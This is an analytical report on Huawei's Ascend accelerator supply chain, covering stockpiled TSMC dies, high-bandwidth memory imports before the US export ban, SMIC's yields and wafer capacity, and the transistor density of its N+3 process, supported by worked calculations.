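In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the options now depend on where the chip's designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. Licence requirements apply to groups of countries that include China,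 and the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. A Chinese design firm in Sophgo's position would therefore face a stricter test than in 2023. However, the foundry still has to find out who its customer is, which is what went wrong in the Sophgo case.

### Claims that Huawei still gets chips from TSMC

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was still supplying Huawei with two other kinds of chip through shell companies. One is the switch chip that connects the accelerators in CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 linked 910Cs. The other is a general-purpose data-centre processor, which they say is made on TSMC's 5nm process, a more advanced process than the one used for the Ascend dies. They also think Huawei is stockpiling the switch chips.

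If they are right, Huawei gains SMIC capacity as well as the chips themselves. SMIC would otherwise have to make the switches and general-purpose processors, using wafers that could go to Ascend dies. Chinese accelerator production would therefore depend partly on TSMC even after the TSMC-made accelerator dies ran out.

The evidence for these claims is thinner than for the 910B, and Patel and colleagues present them as their belief. TSMC maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and it said the same about the Ascend dies. Its answer to the 910C teardown a month later addressed only the accelerator die, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claims about the other chips.

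### What the shipment figures measure

Before the teardowns, analysts could treat Ascend sales as a rough measure of what SMIC could make. The die bank made that measure unreliable. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends across 2024 and 2025. Their split between the 910B and the 910C implies that those units contained 2.0 to 2.2 million compute dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies to ship them.

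A stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered nearly all of that. If the stockpile was 2 million, the officials' minimum, about 1.5 million TSMC dies would have ended up in working accelerators, and SMIC would have had to supply the remaining quarter to third. Both calculations assume that Huawei used the whole stockpile by the end of 2025. Any TSMC dies still in storage would raise SMIC's share, and Patel and colleagues expected some to be left, since they count dies from both foundries in the shipments.

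SMIC could therefore have made anywhere from very few Ascend dies to several hundred thousand or more, and the sales figures for those two years would be consistent with either. Sales become a measure of Chinese manufacturing only once Huawei has used up its stockpile of TSMC-made dies, which Patel and colleagues expected to happen by about June 2026.

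## 2024: High-bandwidth memory and the stockpile built before the export ban

Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use its TSMC-made dies. The 910C and the 64 GB version of the 910B both need four HBM stacks for each compute die, so 2.9 million dies needed 11.6 million stacks. No Chinese company could make HBM in volume in 2024, so Huawei relied on foreign stacks, mostly from Samsung. That December the United States banned the sale of HBM to China but gave suppliers almost a month to comply.

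### How a stack is made

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. To make DRAM stackable, manufacturers etch thousands of vertical holes into each memory die and fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry data and power up and down the stack. Samsung's 16 GB stack of HBM2E, the generation that made up most of China's stockpile, has eight memory dies, each with more than 5,600 vias, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Samsung introduces 3rd generation HBM2E*. The vias take up space that could otherwise hold data. SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 memory stores 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, according to figures in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025).

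A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick, but the industry standard long allowed only 720 micrometres for a whole stack, so manufacturers have to thin the wafers considerably. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes how researchers did this for a test stack. They put copper pillars tipped with solder on the front of the wafer, glued it to a temporary carrier for support, and thinned it to 50 micrometres. They then plated copper pads on the thinned side, released the wafer from the carrier and cut it into dies.

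The researchers then stacked the dies with heat and pressure, which joined the solder on each die to the pads of the one below. The pillars were 40 micrometres apart, and X-ray images showed whether any were misaligned or had failed to join. Samsung and Micron also bond one layer at a time, with a film between the layers. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound in a single step. TrendForce reports that the compound conducts heat about twice as well as the film, which helps because DRAM tolerates heat poorly.

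A base die at the bottom of the stack connects the memory dies to the processor. It also has an area for test circuits, as *DL-PIM* (2025) describes. A packaging company then mounts the finished stack on the interposer, because the stack needs more than a thousand connections to the compute die, too many for an ordinary circuit board.

Every bond is a chance to ruin the stack. If each layer bonds successfully with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per layer, eight layers give

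0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

and twelve layers give about 0.78. Nearly one eight-layer stack in six would fail, and each failure would usually waste seven good layers. If manufacturers mounted stacks without testing them first, a 910C with eight of them would have all its memory working only 27% of the time. They therefore test the stacks and sell only those that work.

The formula is too optimistic for tall stacks, because slight tilts that do no harm in a few layers can add up. Patel, Xie and Bennett think manufacturers lose even more earlier, when they make the memory dies. One difficulty is getting enough power to the top of the stack. For its HBM3E, SK Hynix increased the number of vias almost sixfold, which cut voltage loss on one supply line by up to 75%.

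### A wide connection

The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data wires multiplied by the data rate of each wire. For Samsung's HBM2E stack, dividing by eight to turn bits into bytes, this gives

1,024 wires × 3.2 gigabits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 410 gigabytes per second

Each wire in a high-bandwidth memory stack runs at a fifth of the speed of a wire in GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, which carries 16 gigabits per second. But a GDDR6 chip has only 32 data wires, so it delivers 64 gigabytes a second, according to Micron's technical brief on HBM2E. The eight stacks of a 910C together hold 128 gigabytes and deliver about 3.3 terabytes a second.

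Later generations have raised the data rate, and HBM4 has also doubled the number of wires. The maximum figures below come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

| Generation | Introduced | Data wires | Gigabits per second per wire | Gigabytes per second per stack | Most dies per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
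| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 16 |

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the key-value cache. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters and the cache from memory again.

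Prefill is limited mostly by arithmetic and decode mostly by memory bandwidth. A rough calculation for the 910C shows why memory bandwidth limits decode. Patel and colleagues rate Huawei's 384-chip system at 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 780 trillion per chip. A model with 32 billion two-byte parameters takes up 64 GB, which the chip needs about 20 milliseconds to read. Producing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 64 billion operations, which the chip can do in less than 0.1 milliseconds at peak speed. Its arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time during decode.

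With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the chip still reads the parameters only once, because it can apply each one to every token in the prompt. The reading still takes 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes about 330. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Nvidia's A100, which left roughly 97% of its memory bandwidth unused during prefill with prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

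Operators can make decode more efficient by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters helps produce a token for all of them. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that because each conversation has its own cache, reading the caches remains limited by bandwidth however many users there are. The limits on each stage also vary with the workload. *SPAD* (2025) found in simulations that decode depends more on arithmetic when the chip serves many requests together, and that prefill depends more on memory when prompts are very short or very long.

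Because prefill needs so little bandwidth, it can run on accelerators without HBM. Wei and colleagues used four cheaper accelerators with GDDR memory for prefill and one A100 for decode. Depending on the model, this setup handled up to 3.2 times as much work within set time limits as the best system they tested with only one kind of memory. With the smallest model, however, two A100s did better. A company short of HBM could split the work the same way to save its HBM for decode, as Huawei later did with the two versions of the Ascend 950.

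Training, like prefill, processes many tokens at once. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from how well it did, and this adds a lot of decode to training. Memory bandwidth is also falling further behind arithmetic speed. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Micron said that the arithmetic speed of accelerators roughly triples every two years, while the bandwidth of memory such as HBM less than doubles.

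### Why three companies supply almost all of it

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate HBM because they already led the market for ordinary DRAM, and HBM requires good DRAM dies. It also requires machines for making vias, which *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies as the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary memory factory. Each company keeps its via layout secret, and the layout accounts for much of the difference in quality between their products. Even these companies get lower yields from HBM than from their other memory, but at SK Hynix and Micron high prices more than make up for the losses. Wei and colleagues put the price of HBM3E at about $15 per gigabyte, roughly three times that of GDDR.

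The South Korean company Hanmi also had a near monopoly on the machines that bond the stacks. In April 2025 it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories in a dispute over orders to a competitor. Patel, Xie and Bennett thought that without them SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its most important products within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

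Samsung was the weakest of the three in HBM. It had the lowest yields and had struggled to sell its stacks to Western accelerator makers, which left it with memory that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

### The ban of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024. It restricts any HBM stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area, regardless of generation. The bureau stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold.

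Measurements of an older stack support that statement. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) estimates the base die of an HBM2 stack taken from a graphics card at 7 by 11 millimetres. A stack of that size running at HBM2's top speed would reach about 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, twice the limit. To stay below the limit, Samsung's HBM2E stack would have to cover more than 205 square millimetres.

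Some accounts nevertheless describe a narrower ban. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that it covered anything "more advanced than HBM2E", and The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* repeated this. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, published by Patel's research firm a month earlier, describes a ban on all unmounted stacks, which fits the text of the rule. The difference matters because most of the Chinese stockpile was HBM2E, which Samsung could have kept selling to China under the narrower ban.

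The rule covers stacks made in South Korea because it relies on the foreign direct product rule, which the United States had already used against Huawei. Sellers need a licence to ship HBM to China, and the bureau will normally refuse one if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. An exception lets American and allied suppliers send stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to packaging plants in China, but the chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the finished product generally can't be a restricted AI chip.

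The ban applies to HBM sold on its own. Once a packaging company has mounted HBM beside a processor, the rules for the combined chip apply instead, as long as that chip's main function is processing. The base die in an HBM stack does not count as a processor for this purpose.

The bureau wrote that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that the restrictions were meant to slow China's attempts to produce such chips itself. Yet suppliers did not have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31.

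### Thirteen million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks before the US export ban took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million, more than half of the total stockpile, in the month between the ban's announcement and its enforcement. They add that the American government and the press had signalled the restrictions for many months, so buyers also had time to stock up before December.

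These sales were not necessarily illegal. Exporters could ship HBM to most Chinese customers without a licence until the end of the month, but sales to Huawei had needed one since 2020. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. They don't show that Samsung knew the memory would reach Huawei.

A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for

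13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million units

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Huawei received every stack and lost none in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages worked, which reduces the total to about 1.04 million 910Cs. Some of the memory went into 910Bs, which use half as much.

The size of the stockpile is less certain than such precise figures make it seem. Epoch AI also starts from roughly 13 million stacks, but it appears to have taken that number from SemiAnalysis, which published the original estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation. Teardowns of the 910C show that Huawei used South Korean memory, but not how much it had.

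The stockpile was also of limited use for newer chips. Epoch AI describes most of it as 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, which fit the 910C, but the HBM version of the Ascend 950 needs larger and faster stacks.

### Alleged supplies after the ban

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that Samsung's memory was still reaching China. They described a network of companies that packaged HBM with cheap processors and exported the product, from which buyers in China could recover the memory. They considered the exports technically legal because the ban does not cover memory packaged with a processor. This is questionable because in September they described the processors as non-functional, and processing could hardly be the main function of a product whose processor does not work.

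The public evidence for this trade is indirect and consists mostly of a sharp rise in revenue, beginning soon after the ban, at companies that distributed or packaged Samsung memory. By September, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal after they exposed it. They thought other routes might exist, and reports of smuggling through Hong Kong were still appearing in November 2026.

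Epoch AI used the revenue figures to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It treated all revenue above the companies' usual level as payment for smuggled HBM, at $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative", and any legitimate growth in the companies' sales would make it too high. The estimate also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, whereas the April allegations concerned HBM2E. If those allegations are right, the same revenue could have paid for a different amount of memory, and that memory would not suit the newer Ascends.

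### How memory became the tightest limit

At first, Huawei's stocks of dies and memory were well matched. The 2.9 million TSMC-made dies were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. The memory was enough for 1.6 million if Huawei received all of it, or 1.3 million if it received 80%.

But Huawei could replace the dies more easily than the memory. SMIC was already making Ascend dies and was expanding. Each new die needed four more stacks of HBM, but the legal foreign supply had ended and Chinese memory makers were only beginning to produce their own. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China could make enough compute dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. They assumed no smuggling and, for the first figure, that all of China's advanced chipmaking capacity went to Ascend. Even with a fifth as many dies, memory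 would still have been the tighter limit for accelerators that use HBM.

The Chinese government also seems to have concluded that memory had become the main constraint, as Patel and colleagues argue. They report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. The request is weaker evidence than a production figure, because negotiators also choose their requests based on what they think the other side might grant.

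## 2024 to 2025: SMIC's yields and capacity for Ascend dies

Memory could become Huawei's tightest limit only if SMIC could replace the TSMC-made dies Huawei was using up. SMIC's Ascend output depends on how many wafers it processes on its 7nm-class lines, how many of those wafers go to Ascend, and what share of the dies work. SMIC publishes none of these figures, so they all come from press reports, banks and research firms.

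### Die yield, packaging yield and finished units

Reporters often give a yield for the 910C without stating whether they mean dies, packages or finished units. Finished-unit yield is the number of working accelerators divided by the number the wafers could have supplied if nothing had failed, so it includes both die and package losses.

A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, enough for 40 accelerators. Suppose that 40% of the dies work and that 75% of packages do, as industry sources told CSIS. The wafer then gives 32 good dies, which make 16 packages, of which 12 work. The finished-unit yield is

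12 / 40 = 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%

This assumes somebody tests the dies before packaging. Without testing, both dies in a package would work only 16% of the time, and the same wafer would yield about five working accelerators instead of 12.

### From a phone chip to an accelerator

With the random-defect formula, *Y* = e^(−*AD*), one known yield and die area *A* are enough to work out the defect density *D*, and with it the yield of any other die on the same process. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of them work. That gives

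*D* = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre

At this defect density, about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The yield would be 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre die and 35% for the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre die.

About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get roughly 50 good ones, compared with 14 of the larger dies. Each accelerator needs two dies, so a wafer yields about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs before packaging losses. Huawei gave up some performance to make the 950 with 40% less compute silicon than the 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that Huawei's own plans showed its 2026 chip as less powerful than its best chip of 2025, and treats this as a possible sign of manufacturing limits at SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* is more optimistic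 about this tradeoff, arguing that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

The 35% is probably too high for the 950, because SMIC makes it on N+3, a newer process with finer wiring. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes a TechInsights analyst who expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 even for phone chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that the process would not be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger than phone chips.

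The 70% yield for the phone chip is also an assumption, and small changes in it greatly change the estimate for the 910C. The 910C's die is 4.9 times as large as the phone chip, so its yield is the phone chip's yield raised to the power of 4.9. That gives a 910C yield of 8% if 60% of the phone chips worked, and 34% if 80% did.

Real defects also tend to cluster, for instance along a scratch or near the edge of the wafer. Several then hit the same die, and more of the other dies escape. A common correction is

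*Y* = (1 + *AD*/*α*)^(−*α*)

where a smaller *α* means more clustering. With *α* at 2 and the phone chip still at 70%, the yield of the 910C's die rises from 18% to 26%, and that of the 950's from 35% to 41%.

Huawei can also sell dies with faulty cores switched off. Suppose, for illustration, that a die has 25 cores, like the 910B, that the cores cover 60% of its area, and that a defect in one core disables only that core. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 18% of dies would be flawless, but about half would have at least 20 working cores and no defects elsewhere. The reported yield for the same wafers could therefore be 18% or about 50%, depending on whether it includes dies with disabled cores.

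Other failures also lower the yield. Some dies have no defect but run too slowly or need too much voltage. A mistake in the mask or the alignment can ruin the same part of every die, however small the die is.

### The reported yields

The most widely repeated figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), this had made Ascend production profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%, in line with yields for similar chips elsewhere. The reported profit is plausible because doubling the die yield halves the wafer cost of each good die. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* specifies that the 40% figure was for the 910C on SMIC's N+2 process.

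Three months later, an analyst at the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities put the 910C's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). TechNode attributes the low yield to SMIC's lithography, which suggests that Mizuho meant the yield of dies. If Mizuho instead meant finished units and the newspaper's sources meant dies, a packaging yield of 75% would reconcile the two figures, since 75% of 40% is 30%.

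If the vast majority of 910Cs still contained TSMC dies, a SMIC yield reported in early 2025 applied to only a small part of production. Huawei could even have made the Ascend business profitable by packaging TSMC dies, without any improvement at SMIC.

Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI accelerators, also relies on SMIC's N+2 process for its best chips. Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. This is clearly a die yield, and it is close to the 18% that Epoch AI's assumption implies for the 910C, although the two companies' dies may differ in size and in how well they tolerate defects. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that in late 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley cut its forecast of SMIC's revenue from Huawei's AI chips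 by more than half because of low yields.

The newest figures are from a forecasting model by Goldman Sachs, another investment bank. Kim (2026), in *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028*, gives the model's estimates of SMIC's yield as 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. Kim puts TSMC's yield on its 7nm process at more than 90% for some designs, but does not specify which chips the SMIC estimates cover. The 23% is more plausible as a yield for large AI dies, in which case about 74% of phone chips would work. It can hardly be an average for everything SMIC makes on its advanced lines, because if only 23% of phone chips worked, fewer than one in 1,000 dies of the 910C's size would.

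The reported die yields range from about 20% to 40%. The later figures are lower than the one from February 2025, but SMIC did not necessarily get worse. The figures may cover different dies, and a move to N+3 would lower the average. Still, they don't support the idea that Huawei was close to its 60% target.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called this estimate conservative. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that, according to CSIS's industry sources, SMIC had overcome a key obstacle to expanding its 7nm production by acquiring American deposition and other machines.

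Goldman Sachs expects SMIC to expand faster, by 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month every year through 2031, yet it seems to start from a much lower base. The bank forecasts that China's supply of these wafers will grow by 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026), and Kim gives the supply in 2035 as 410,000 wafers a month. Working back ten years gives a 2025 supply of

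410,000 / 1.46¹⁰ ≈ 9,300 wafers a month

That is about a fifth of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues expected. Goldman most likely counts only the part of each wafer that works, since 45,000 wafers at a yield of 21% come to the same amount. If it counts whole wafers, the two estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by a factor of almost five. Goldman estimates that China's supply fell 92% short of its demand in 2025 and will still be 34% short in 2035.

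In Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, Ascend uses at most 20,000 wafers a month. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, so their figure of millions of dies a month must be per year. A 20% yield would give 3.8 million good dies a year, and a 40% yield would give 7.7 million. Morgan Stanley's limit is almost the same, at 18,000 wafers a month for AI chips by 2027, so the bank is pessimistic mainly about yield.

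Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 gives a rough idea of their own yield assumption. If all 60,000 wafers a month went to Ascend, they would hold enough dies for 28.8 million 910Cs a year. They forecast a little over 5 million, which implies a finished-unit yield of about 17%. If the packaging yield were 75%, the die yield would be 23%, the same as in Goldman's model.

For 2025, they expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would take 6,500 wafers a month at a yield of 40% and 13,000 at 20%, both well within their estimate of SMIC's capacity. They thought many of these dies would have to wait for memory, and they rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as far too low.

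### Who else wants the wafers

Patel and colleagues report that Ascend received a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity in 2025 because phone processors made better business sense. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, a wafer yields either about 320 chips the size of the Kirin 9020 or enough dies for seven 910Cs. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, and making 10 million processors a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month.

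Huawei could cut back on phone chips to make more accelerators. Patel and colleagues think China could do without those phone chips, because other Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo still get their processors from TSMC. Huawei can't get processors from TSMC, so it would sell fewer phones.

Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, including up to 300,000 of its best models. If all 500,000 used two dies as large as the 910C's and a fifth of the dies worked, Cambricon would need about 5,200 wafers a month. That is a lot for one customer but less than a tenth of the 60,000 a month forecast for 2026.

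Cambricon has many competitors, though. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices in the summer of 2026. But this figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive credited the next quarter's record revenue partly to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Those mostly use older processes too, so SMIC's results are weak evidence of a shortage at 7nm.

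### The factories linked to Huawei

SMIC may not remain the only source of Ascend dies. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year, and two more would follow in 2026. At full output, the three together could make more than SMIC was then making on comparable lines, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). The newspaper's sources did not make clear who owned the factories. Huawei replied that it had no plans for its own plants, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency* (2025).

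Patel and colleagues nevertheless believe that Huawei owns and operates them. They say that SiCarrier, a company Huawei created to copy foreign chipmaking machines, raised $2.8 billion and is putting the money into factories staffed by Huawei employees. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

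If the spending estimate is right, it is good evidence that Huawei controls factories. SiCarrier needs foreign machines to study, but it wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth every year. Huawei's denial could still be literally true, because the factories could legally belong to a company in the growing network of shell companies that Patel and colleagues describe around Huawei.

The newspaper's sources expected China's total output of AI chips to triple in 2026. RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* adds that SMIC intended to double its output of 7nm processors that year, so the new factories would have had to contribute about as much as SMIC had made in 2025. That was ambitious because two of the three plants had not yet opened, and a new factory needs time to fill its lines and raise its yields. SMIC's own target was also ambitious, because Patel and colleagues forecast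 only a third more wafers for 2026. To double its output, SMIC would also have had to get about 50% more working chips from each wafer.

In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry, which suggests that the new plants had not become an alternative for SMIC's other customers. The plants may still have been operating, since a factory that works only for Huawei might not count as a foundry.

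### Does SMIC still limit Ascend production?

Patel and colleagues predicted that by the end of 2025 SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend production. To help test this prediction, the table shows how many wafers a month Huawei would need to make a million accelerators a year. Each row starts from a yield for the Kirin 9020 and uses the random-defect formula to calculate the yields of the larger dies. The calculation assumes that 75% of packages work.

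| Phone chip yield | 910C die yield | Wafers a month for 1 million 910Cs a year | 950 die yield | Wafers a month for 1 million 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 80,000 | 13% | 11,800 |
| 60% | 8% | 33,000 | 23% | 6,900 |
| 70% | 18% | 15,700 | 35% | 4,400 |
| 80% | 34% | 8,200 | 52% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 60% | 4,600 | 74% | 2,100 |

With 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply a million 910Cs a year if at least 14% of the dies worked. All the reported yields are higher than that. Patel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. If SMIC's capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, a million dies a year would take 9% of it at a yield of 20% but 17% at a yield of 10%, so this claim has less room for error.

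Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM will be enough for at most 300,000 910Cs in 2026. At a die yield of 20%, those would need only 4,200 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's estimated capacity. The claim that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck therefore holds for accelerators with HBM at any plausible yield. The memory limit also explains how Chinese designers can compete for scarce 7nm wafers while Huawei, SMIC's largest customer, is short of memory.

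The claim is less certain for accelerators that don't use HBM, such as the slower version of the Ascend 950, because an HBM shortage doesn't limit how many Huawei can make. At the yields in the 70% row, 1.5 million 950s a year would need 6,600 wafers a month. If N+3 has twice as many defects per square centimetre, the die yield falls to 12% and the requirement rises to 18,700 wafers a month. That is nearly all of the 20,000 wafers in Patel and colleagues' baseline, and Cambricon and Huawei's own phones would be competing for any additional wafers.

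SMIC's wafer supply could also limit Ascend production again once Chinese companies make more HBM. Epoch AI says Huawei could stretch scarce memory by pairing more computing power with each gigabyte, but each accelerator would then need more silicon. Huawei's published plans also have the Ascend 970 reaching four times the 950's performance in 2028, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the gain came from extra silicon alone, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much as a 950, and making a million a year would take almost 15,000 wafers a month at the yields in the 70% row.

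## Late 2025 to 2026: SMIC's N+3 process and the imported machines behind it

How much silicon future Ascend chips need depends partly on how densely SMIC can pack transistors. Its densest process in production, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from teardown measurements, after observers had guessed that it was a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. N+3's features were significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

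TechInsights reserved its detailed dimensions for subscribers. Ahmad and Wagner published their own in June 2026, along with measurements of a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. N6 belongs to the same generation as N+3, but TSMC uses EUV for some N6 layers.

### Fine wires and ordinary density

Designers assemble logic circuits from standard cells, small blocks of equal height that stand side by side in rows. Density depends mainly on the height of the cells and on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates along a row. Ahmad and Wagner's figures fit a simple relation, with both lengths in micrometres and density in millions of transistors per square millimetre:

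density ≈ 1.47 / (gate pitch × cell height)

For N+3, the formula gives 1.47 / (0.057 × 0.228) ≈ 113. The N+2 density in the table comes from the same formula, and the last two columns are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates for processes SMIC has not yet shipped.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+4 | SMIC N+5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 | 198 | 170 |
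| Million transistors per mm² | 93 | 113 | 108 | 138 | 164 |

The pitch of the finest wires, 32.5 nanometres on N+3, does not appear in the formula. These wires run along the rows inside the cells, so they affect density only through the cell height. Each N+3 cell has five of them between two power lines, which are 55 nanometres wide and shared with the neighbouring rows. The fine wires average about 22.75 nanometres in width, which leaves gaps of 9.75, so the height should be

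55 + 5 × 22.75 + 6 × 9.75 ≈ 227 nanometres

That is almost exactly the 228 that Ahmad and Wagner measured. Cells on N+2 and N6 have only four such wires, about 40 nanometres apart. SMIC therefore used much of the finer pitch to fit in a fifth wire, which makes the transistors easier to connect, and made the cell only a little shorter.

Intel's 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signal wires. James explains that this let Intel use a 36-nanometre pitch in its Panther Lake processors, although the process supports 32. By the formula, 18A's gate pitch multiplied by its cell height is about 8,000 square nanometres, compared with 13,000 for N+3.

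Density is also a poor guide to speed. Transistors with more fins carry more current and switch faster. TSMC offers N6 customers compact cells with two fins per transistor and faster cells with three, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin logic cells in the Kirin 9030. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. SMIC's process accounts for only part of that difference, because Apple's cores are better designed as well as made on denser TSMC processes.

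N+3 is better described as "6nm-class" than "5nm-class". Its density is close to that of N6 and half that of N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 is about as dense as TSMC's N5, which makes N+3 roughly 18% less dense than N5. They also found that the main core of Apple's M1, a 5nm chip from 2020, was 57% faster than the Kirin's at similar power. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, puts the performance of China's logic chips at 7nm and 5nm levels, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026).

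### Yield, and the Ascends that use N+3

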